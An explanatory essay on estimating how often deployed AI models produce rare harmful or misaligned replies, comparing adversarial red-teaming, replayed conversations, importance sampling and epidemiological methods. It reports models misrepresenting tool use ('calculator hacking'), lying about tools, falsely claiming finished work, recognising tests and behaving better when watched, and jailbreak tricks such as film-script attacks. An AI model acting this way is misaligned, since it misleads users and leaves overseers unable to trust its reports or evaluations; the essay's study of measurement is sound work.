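Predictions from an adversarial test can be far too low, as they were for help with non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 passed every Challenging Prompt in this category, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 bad replies per 100,000. The actual rate was 16 times higher and had hardly changed since GPT-5.2.

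The simulation beat the fitted line in six of nine categories. The evidence that it was better on average is weaker than it looks, because the forecasts changed. Williams and colleagues registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release, and those forecasts were not significantly better than the line (p = 0.13). They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after release, before looking at the deployment data, and these were significantly better (p = 0.006). They then corrected an error that had made the fitted line look worse than it was, which raised the p-value to 0.047. They say this last test shouldn't count as confirmatory, since they had already seen the outcomes. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" in its shorter account, which leaves out this history.

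On average, the simulation was no better than the previous-rate baseline (p = 0.66), though it was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the previous rate hard to beat. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

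That split favors the simulation somewhat. The 11 categories were selected because the previous rate was off by a factor of at least 1.5, and a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change. Still, the previous rate can never predict an increase, and the simulation sometimes did. For example, it correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do a calculation and presents it as a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it tripled, ending at 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

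To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The requests and the model were the same as in deployment, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. This accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software than ChatGPT used, which they have since fixed. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, but they haven't yet shown that forecasts for a later release are that accurate.

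Recent conversations are probably better for this purpose than old ones. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during this time, so changes in what users asked explain only part of the variation.

### What the simulation left out

The data came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history, and conversations with file attachments. They also excluded OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the API, and users of the coding agent Codex.

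These exclusions could matter a lot for misuse, because someone planning a crime has a reason to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing. The validation can't detect this effect, since the deployment rates used to check the forecasts had the same exclusions. The forecast and actual rates for violent crime were both 15.9 per 100,000, but that match only applies to the users who remained.

The method is also harder to apply to agents, whose replies depend on files, websites and other systems. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, earlier tool results and read-only network services.

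They then showed a GPT-5.4-based judge pairs of real and simulated continuations. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra materials, it did so 11.6% of the time. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones, but this tested realism on internal coding work and did not forecast rates for outside customers.

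### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers don't have access to a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and compared the results with those from deployment.

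The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, only a little better than chance. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

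*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. About 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the deployment rate. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a problem affecting one reply in 100 from one affecting one in 100,000, but it would rarely show whether a developer had met a specific target.

WildChat did worst in six categories linked to agents and tools, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight categories of this type, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average. The finding that WildChat did worse in these categories is more credible than the factor of 37, since WildChat contains hardly any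 agentic work and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user.

WildChat can still reveal a new problem. GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, which the models in the original WildChat conversations didn't do. Replaying those conversations with GPT-5.1 produced it at about the same rate as in deployment.

Sheahan and Carroll also found the best evidence that adversarial tests can predict something about ordinary use. They had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and an OpenAI model judged whether anything was wrong with each reply. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The same model did better on both measures in 53 of the 55 pairs.

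They are unsure why the two scores rank models similarly. Ordinary conversations may reveal something that also affects high-stakes behaviour, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failings such as hallucination. Both scores also followed a similar trend over time, and any two measures that track release dates will rank models similarly. The agreement concerns rank, not rates, and WildChat is only a stand-in for deployment. When OpenAI compared successive versions of its own models, the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in only 16 of 27 cases. Adversarial tests may therefore distinguish models that differ a lot but be unreliable for comparing one release with the next.

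### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Disease testing has no close equivalent. Some patients' blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it, but taking a swab doesn't change whether a patient is infected.

This affects f directly. Suppose the model recognises 80% of the film-script attempts as tests and refuses all of those. The testers would measure an attack success rate of 8%, while ordinary users still succeeded 40% of the time. Testers could also overestimate the rate if a model plays along with a scenario because it seems fictional.

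Models can recognise many tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, OpenAI reports, 5.1% of replayed ones.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning. In tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. This reasoning also seemed to affect its decisions more in those tests than in replayed conversations. The search can miss a model that recognises a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists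 as a limitation of its risk assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Training can make test results misleading even if a model never recognises a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether developers' training has just taught models to game the published alignment benchmarks. A developer that trains on film-script attacks and then tests with film-script attacks will measure a large improvement, whether or not the training has reduced the other 3,800 harmful conversations.

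### Attackers who adapt

People who want harmful outputs adapt to the developer's defences, and they can read about a defence online and try something else the same day. A virus can also evolve to escape a test, but not deliberately or that quickly.

Replaying old conversations can't fully capture how users will react to a new model's refusals, because those users were writing to the old model. Suppose the developer fixes the film-script trick, so that it works 4% of the time instead of 40%. Replaying last month's 3,000 attempts gives a forecast of 120 harmful conversations. But the new model will refuse the other 2,880 attempts. If each refused user then starts one new conversation with a different trick that works a quarter of the time, this will add 720 harmful conversations, bringing the group's total to 840, seven times the forecast.

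There is some evidence that ordinary users don't adapt this much. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's users with its replies to prefixes from its own users, to measure the effect of changes in what people asked. The rates differed by at most about 2.5 times in any category. In early experiments, simulating several turns of conversation instead of one didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. However, these results are averages over a broad population during a series of fairly similar releases. A few hundred determined attackers could change their methods completely without affecting the rate for a category like harassment.

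When people keep trying, it also matters whether the rate is per conversation or per person. If an attack works in 1% of conversations, a person who tries it in 50 has about a 39% chance of at least one success. The rate per conversation is right for estimating how many harmful outputs the model produces. For a harm like weapon instructions, where one success may be all an attacker needs, the developer should also estimate how many people succeed.

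### What red-teaming is still needed for

Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible without estimating how often it happens. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof" and exempt this use from most of their criticism. Red-teaming also finds failures that nobody had thought to look for, which the developer can then add to the categories it tracks in replayed and real conversations.

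A developer also needs it for harms too rare to show up in a replay. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

Replaying past conversations also can't show how a model will handle requests that a new product makes possible. If a developer is about to let its model send payments, for example, its past conversations contain no requests to send them. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a large change in what a model can do. Testers can write the missing conversations themselves, but they will have to guess which ones users will have.

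Red-teaming is also the natural way to test a defence against people who keep trying. For this purpose, a developer can sensibly report the share of goals that attackers achieve in 392 tries, provided it states the number of tries and compares the share only with results from the same number of tries.

Finally, testers' results can support conditional forecasts. If the developer measures a 40% success rate for the film-script trick, it can estimate that 30,000 people trying the trick would produce about 12,000 harmful conversations, more than twice its current total from all causes. That may be reason enough to block the trick before release, even though a red-team log can't show how many people will use it next month.

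## Harms too rare to appear in a random sample

Suppose the developer audits 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations for one serious harm, working instructions for a weapon, and reviewers find none. The audit's best estimate is zero, which may be badly wrong. In the earlier breakdown by category, the flags missed 400 weapons conversations in a month. A random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.4 of them on average, and about two samples in three would contain none.

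### The rule of three

If a share p of conversations is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero. They recommend it for samples of more than 30. (The rule puts the whole 5% on one side. A two-sided 95% interval, like most of those in earlier sections, has an upper limit of about 3.7/n.)

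For the developer's clean audit, the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, so there could still be up to about 3,000 missed weapons conversations among the 9,980,000 unflagged ones. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the harmful conversations they read, the limit rises to 5/10,000, or about 5,000 missed conversations.

Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes a random sample of three million conversations, none of them harmful. Reviewers who read 20,000 a month would need twelve and a half years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. Even at a rate of one in a million, a model that handles ten million conversations a month would produce ten harmful ones a month.

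Adding upper limits together as if they were estimates gives a misleadingly high total. Suppose the audit looked for ten kinds of harm and found none. Each kind has a limit of 3,000, so the limits sum to 30,000. But the same 10,000 conversations contained none of the ten kinds, so the limit for all ten together is also 3,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations, and recommends carrying the full range of uncertainty through those calculations instead.

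The stratified audit needs this treatment when reviewers find no harmful outputs among its 8,000 low-score conversations. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 3,700 harmful conversations in that stratum. If reviewers also find 30 among the 2,000 near the threshold, the upper limit for that stratum is about 4,050. The two limits add up to more than 7,700, but drawing plausible values for each stratum and adding the draws gives a 95% upper limit of about 6,900 for the two strata together.

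### What a clean red-team result can prove

Developers often report clean results from sets of adversarial prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change our estimate of the model's failure rate. Kaur compares the probability of a clean result if the model fails at some worrying rate with the probability if it fails at half that rate.

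Take a set of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. If the model fails on 1% of such prompts, it has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. If it fails on 0.5%, the chance is 7.4%. A clean result is therefore about 14 times as likely from the safer model, which is strong evidence. The evidence weakens quickly as the harm gets rarer:

| Worrying failure rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Chance at half that rate | Clean prompts needed for tenfold evidence |
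|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 460,514 |

In the second row, someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely would still give the worse one a 43% chance after a clean result. In the last row, a clean result would barely change their estimate. Comparing with a model that never fails, rather than one that fails at half the rate, would only halve the number of prompts needed.

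A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result, depending on the failure rates being compared. If the worse model's rate is 0.1%, one failure in 520 multiplies the odds that the model is the worse one by 1.5, while a clean result divides them by 1.3. If the worse model's rate is 1%, one failure is evidence for the safer model, because the worse one would be expected to fail about five times.

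If none of 520 test prompts produces a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur points out that this limit applies to the failure rate on prompts like those in the test, not to the rate in deployment.

Skilled red-teamers can get much more evidence from fewer attempts if their methods separate safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a model withstands it, the odds that the model is safe are multiplied by nine. If the campaign instead breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, the odds are multiplied by only 1.5. Withstanding five independent repeats of this weaker campaign would multiply them by 7.6, still less than one run of the better campaign. A campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence about which kind a model is, however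 high its attack success rate.

These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. A developer can measure how often a campaign breaks unsafe models by running it on a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results. The share of safe models that a campaign breaks is even harder to measure, because the developer needs a model it already knows is safe. If the model under test recognises the campaign and behaves better than usual, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than the calculation suggests.

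### Trials that are not independent

All these figures assume independent trials. Benchmark authors often write prompts in families, by rewording one request or filling in a template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family tends to refuse the rest. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family.

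With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. If each family passed or failed as a unit, there would be about 21 trials and the limit would be about 13%. Kaur treats the design effect as an approximation and recommends modeling the clustering for published limits.

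Repeated replies to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of such responses, so a reader can't calculate their share of the total. An adaptive campaign is an extreme case, because a hundred prompts that are each based on the previous reply count as one trial.

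Random audits are safer, provided the developer draws conversations one by one. If 20 people wrote all 400 missed weapons conversations, 20 each, a random draw of 10,000 conversations would still have a 33% chance of including at least one, the same as if 400 different people had written them. But a developer with 500,000 users, each with 20 conversations, might find it easier to pick 500 users at random and read everything they wrote. That is also 10,000 conversations, but the chance of picking any of the 20 people is only 2%. Applying the rule of three to this sample would give the same limit of 3,000, which would not be valid.

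Even a properly drawn audit measures harm only in the month it sampled. If 20 people can produce all the harm of one kind, 20 more could double it the next month.

### Making rare replies common

A developer can also change the model so that it gives harmful replies often, and then correct for the change. This is importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events.

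For a given prompt, let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives the reply x, and let Q(x) be the probability that an altered, less safe version gives it. The developer draws n replies from the altered version and has a judge label them. Each harmful reply gets the weight

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

and the estimated chance of harm is the sum of the weights divided by n. A harmful reply that the altered version gives 5,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/5,000 of a reply. The random audit used the same principle when it weighted each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection.

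The developer can calculate both probabilities because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each with a known probability. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole reply. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered version has some chance of giving every harmful reply that the original can give.

Suppose the original model replies harmfully to a certain prompt once in 10,000 times, sometimes with a list of steps and more often in the form of a story. Here are two altered versions, each of which replies harmfully half the time:

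| Harmful reply | Original | Balanced version | Weight | Lopsided version | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| List of steps | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 49.95% | 0.00004 |
| Story | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.05% | 0.16 |

Of 500 replies from the balanced version, about 250 are harmful. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or 0.01%, which matches the true rate, and its standard error is 4.5% of that. It would take five million replies from the original model to get the same precision.

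The lopsided version almost never produces the story, which is the original's main way of causing harm. Its estimate is therefore far off in every single run, although the average over many runs is correct. In 78% of runs, none of the 500 replies is a story, and the estimate is 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. One story adds 0.16/500, or 0.032 percentage points, which makes the estimate more than three times too high.

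### Why large weights are hard to notice

In the runs without a story, every harmful reply has the same weight, so the sample looks reliable. An ordinary 95% interval would be about 0.0018% to 0.0022%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this is a general problem. The altered version rarely gives the replies that contribute most to the error, so a sample is unlikely to include them and reveal the error.

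They split the error into two parts:

(standard error ÷ true rate)² = ((1 − r)/r + D/r) ÷ n

r is the share of the altered version's replies that are harmful. D measures how much the mix of harmful replies differs between the altered version and the original, and is zero if the proportions are the same. Both altered versions in the table have an r of 0.5, but D is 0 for the balanced one and about 640 for the lopsided one. A developer that alters a model to produce harmful replies as often as possible may increase r slightly and D enormously.

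Long replies make this worse because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the two versions' probabilities differ by 5% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight after 200 tokens is off by a factor of about 17,000.

### Tests on language models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to five small open-weight models. It first shows that checking one reply per prompt can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

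They made the altered versions by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs. In broad terms, they found a direction in that activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly removed it so that the model refused less. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they could blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after the opening tokens. They then chose the settings that looked most efficient on a tenth of the requests.

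Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas at that rate 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. The gain is far smaller than the 10,000-fold gain from the balanced version above, because real replies have very uneven weights.

The check is weak for the rarest harms. The brute-force estimates came from 10,000 replies per request. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of that size would include about one, and the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful replies. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and nothing in the study can confirm them.

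A rival group, Liu, Didier and colleagues, found larger errors when they tested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 replies per estimate (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). For requests about illegal goods, the method estimated that 0.57% of replies were harmful, compared with 0.25% in a sample of 10,000 ordinary replies. The effective sample size was 1, so the estimate rested on about one harmful reply.

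Liu and colleagues' own method samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through the replies, copies the unfinished ones that seem likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to compensate. Its estimate for illegal goods was 0.31%. The comparison covers few prompts and five runs of each method, and Liu and colleagues had an interest in the result.

They also tested what happens if the definition of harm changes, as it does when a developer revises its policies. Using a small story-writing model, they lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the old samples. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because its altered model rarely wrote the stories that only the new threshold counted as toxic. The versions of Liu and colleagues' method were off by 1% to 14%. A developer that uses importance sampling should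 therefore draw new replies whenever it widens a category of harm.

Yang and colleagues calculate that ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion replies to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10%, which makes it difficult to test any method on events that rare. They instead estimated the chance that a given word appears in a reply, which they could check accurately by other means. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even including the computation used to train the altered model. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the worst 5% of estimates were still off by a factor of about 16 or more. They haven't shown that the method does as well on harm, which is harder to define than the presence of a word.

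In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a random input leads very small models to produce a particular next word. Importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest words. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. It scored best when they penalised underestimates heavily, but their own method usually did better under a more even penalty. A developer deciding whether to release a model may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. These results support the description of the field as "still in its infancy" in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026).

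### Forecasting the worst prompt

The chance of a harmful reply depends heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4, one of the models tested, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one of the rewordings. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that harm will be rare across the thousands of variants users will send.

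Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use a small sample of prompts to predict how likely the worst prompts in a larger set are to produce a given behaviour. They call this likelihood a prompt's elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample, suggests that the highest elicitation probability should grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases.

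One method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, so the worst of 100 prompts would have a probability of roughly 10⁻⁶. The worst of all 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in prompts has therefore shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. An attacker could make practical use of a prompt that works one time in 60, even though no prompt in the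 original test worked more than once in 10,000 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

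Most of these tests measured harm as the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Its forecasts, for up to 10,000 prompts, were off by an average factor of about 1.5.

Many prompts that each rarely produce harm can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of about a factor of 20.

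The forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. In the study by Jones and colleagues, one model wrote all of them from the same instructions. An attacker who learns from each refusal will change their prompts, and the study leaves such changes to later work. The forecasts also covered at most 500,000 prompts, and a popular chatbot gets far more than that in a day.

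### Rare replies and rare prompts

Importance sampling of replies estimates the chance that a given prompt leads to a harmful reply, but not how often people send that prompt. How much this helps the developer depends on whether its 400 missed weapons conversations come from rare prompts or from rare harmful replies to common ones.

The harmful replies might come from four million ordinary conversations, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of producing one. The developer could then draw 10,000 prompts at random from its unflagged traffic and generate 500 replies to each with an altered model. About 4,000 of those prompts would carry the risk, so the developer could estimate the total number of harmful replies well, even though an ordinary audit of 10,000 conversations would probably find none.

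Alternatively, 400 people might each have sent a carefully written prompt that always gets a harmful reply. Two-thirds of random samples of 10,000 prompts would include none of the 400, and the estimate would be close to zero however many replies the developer generated. Importance sampling could therefore improve on OpenAI's limit of one in 200,000 messages for replayed conversations only where common prompts occasionally get harmful replies. Serious misuse seems more likely to come from rare prompts.

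Extending Jones and colleagues' line from the sampled prompts wouldn't reliably account for attackers' prompts. Attackers write their prompts to defeat the model's safeguards, so there is little reason to expect these prompts to lie on the same line as everyone else's.

The judge's false alarms also remain in the estimate, and they can far outnumber the real cases when harm is this rare.

### Pooled tests and sentinel clinics

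Epidemiologists have two established ways to look for rare infections with few tests. In pooled testing, a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture once. The economist Robert Dorfman proposed this in 1943 as a way to screen US army recruits for syphilis. If pools of k people test positive at a rate R, and the test is accurate, then

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/k)

If a laboratory tests 50,000 people in 1,000 pools of 50 and 25 pools are positive, the prevalence is about 0.05%. The rule of three still applies to pooled samples, so ruling out a prevalence of one in a million requires samples from three million people, but pools of 50 reduce the number of tests to 60,000.

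Most of this saving doesn't carry over to conversations. A laboratory test costs about the same for a pool as for one person, but a reviewer or model judge that checks 50 conversations at once still has to read all of them. Pooling can also dilute a weakly positive sample until the test misses it, and a judge could similarly overlook one harmful reply among 50 conversations.

Checking conversations in batches would save work if one quick check could clear a whole batch. For example, if nobody could give working instructions for a certain weapon without naming one of a few ingredients, a text search could clear every conversation that names none of them. Users could evade the search with code words, so the developer would also need to read a random sample of the cleared conversations.

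Sentinel clinics, which keep testing the same kind of patient, are a better model for AI logs. A developer could similarly keep sampling from a fixed group of conversations. Suppose 100,000 conversations a month are about microbiology, and these include 300 of the 400 missed weapons conversations. A random sample of 1,000 from this group would have a 95% chance of including at least one, compared with 4% for a random sample of 1,000 from all unflagged traffic.

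If reviewers found no cases of the harm, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 300 cases within the group and no limit for the other 9.9 million conversations. The group is useful for noticing a new problem early and following its trend, as long as the developer keeps picking the conversations the same way. It is also best to keep the choice of group secret, because people who know which topics the developer watches can disguise their requests.

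## What to count and what to publish

Outsiders can check or correct a developer's rates only if they have the underlying counts and know what unit each count uses. US states, for example, published how many COVID-19 tests they had done, but not all states defined a test the same way.

### People, specimens and encounters

*Understanding Percent Positivity*, from Public Health Madison & Dane County, illustrates the problem with a small example. Ten people take 13 tests, and three of them account for the four positive results. Dividing positive tests by all tests gives 31%, and dividing positive people by all people gives 30%. Dividing positive people by all tests gives 23%, which mixes two units and falls as people are retested more often.

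The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort that compiled the states' figures, distinguished three units in its *Data Definitions*. A count of specimens includes every sample. A count of test encounters includes each person at most once a day. A count of people includes each person only the first time they take a test. Where it had a reliable series, the project used encounters for 13 states and territories, specimens for 19 and people for 3. The national total added these different units together, so the project called it an estimate at best.

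Maryland reported two of the units. According to the project's *Maryland Overview* (2021), the state had 330,186 confirmed cases by 19 January 2021, from tests of 3,062,107 people and 6,510,156 specimens. Positivity since the start of the pandemic was 10.8% of people or 5.1% of specimens. An identical state that published only the number of people tested would have seemed to have about twice Maryland's positivity per specimen.

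No fixed factor converts one unit into another. Maryland had 2.1 specimens per person, while another state in the COVID Tracking Project's records had 1.7 in March 2021. Counts of people also become less useful over time. On 7 March, the second state added 877 specimens but only 396 people, because the rest came from people it had already counted. Someone who tested negative in summer and positive in March would add a case without adding a person tested, so daily positivity calculated from new people tested could exceed 100%.

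Widely used dashboards had the same problem. Johns Hopkins University used to divide cases by total "results", which meant tests, encounters or specimens depending on the state, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Lack of test positivity standards for COVID-19 demands recalculation*. Labeling the unit helps a lot. CDC's *United States Laboratory Testing* labeled its totals as laboratory tests, not individual people.

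### One week in four units

AI developers can choose from at least four units: messages, conversations, user-weeks (one user active in one week) and agent runs, in which the model carries out a task over many steps. Here is an invented week with five users. Each agent run counts as one conversation, and each of its steps as one message.

| User | Conversations | Of which agent runs | Model's messages | Harmful messages | Conversations with harm |
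|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 0 | 600 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 6 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 5 | 2,000 | 9 | 4 |

The model produced something harmful in 0.45% of messages, 4% of conversations, 20% of agent runs and 60% of user-weeks. All four rates are correct, but a developer that wanted to look good would publish the rate per message, and a critic would prefer the rate per user-week.

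The rate per message is the easiest to dilute. If user C's runs became twice as long but still had only one harmful step, the rate would fall from 0.45% to 0.28%. Heavy users can also dominate it. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released the messages between ten people and an AI companion over periods of up to 120 days. Two of the ten relationships contain 73% of the 27,218 messages and the smallest contains 115, so a rate per message would mostly describe two people.

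User-weeks give every user equal weight, but a weekly rate doesn't determine how many users are affected over a longer period. If the same users are active all year and 0.15% of them are affected each week, the share affected at least once could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are always the same people, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week. Developers should therefore publish rates in more than one unit, using the same definition of harm for each.

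### When testing changes the rate

Repeated testing can bias positivity even when symptoms don't determine who gets tested. In autumn 2020, Ohio State University required students living on campus to take a weekly COVID-19 test, and isolated those who tested positive. Schnell, Wascher and Rempala (2023) showed in *Overcoming Repeated Testing Schedule Bias in Estimates of Disease Prevalence* that positivity in such a programme usually overstates prevalence among the people still in it.

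Suppose everyone takes a test every seven days, a seventh of them each day, and 0.1% of people catch the virus per day. The people due for a test today have had seven days to catch it since their last negative result, so about 0.7% are infected. People who took a test yesterday have had only one day, so about 0.1% are infected. The average across the population is 0.4%, so positivity is 1.75 times the true rate. As the gap between tests grows, the ratio approaches 2. Testing more people on the same schedule doesn't reduce this bias. In simulations with less regular schedules, Schnell and colleagues found that positivity settled at about 30% to 50% above the true rate.

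Positivity can also stay constant while prevalence changes. *A Counterfactual Framework for Estimating Infectious Disease Prevalence Under Repeated Testing* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 15 people, five of them infected. Three people take a test each weekday, and the one who tests positive leaves the group. Nobody else catches the virus. Positivity is 33% every day, while prevalence among the people remaining falls from 5 in 15 (33%) on Monday to 1 in 11 (9%) on Friday.

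The correction by Schnell and colleagues starts by estimating the number of healthy people. In this example, a healthy person has a one-in-five chance of taking the test each day, so each negative result represents five healthy people, and Wednesday's two negatives represent ten. Thirteen people remain in the group, so three must be infected, and prevalence is 3/13, or 23%. This is inverse-probability weighting again, applied to the negatives because a healthy person's chance of taking the test depends only on the schedule. It assumes that infected people don't recover before they test positive.

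Schnell and colleagues applied this to 11,692 Ohio State students. Their corrected estimates generally fell during each week of classes, which suggests that students caught the virus at weekends and that testing then detected the infections. Positivity did not show this pattern, although the two measures broadly agreed over the semester.

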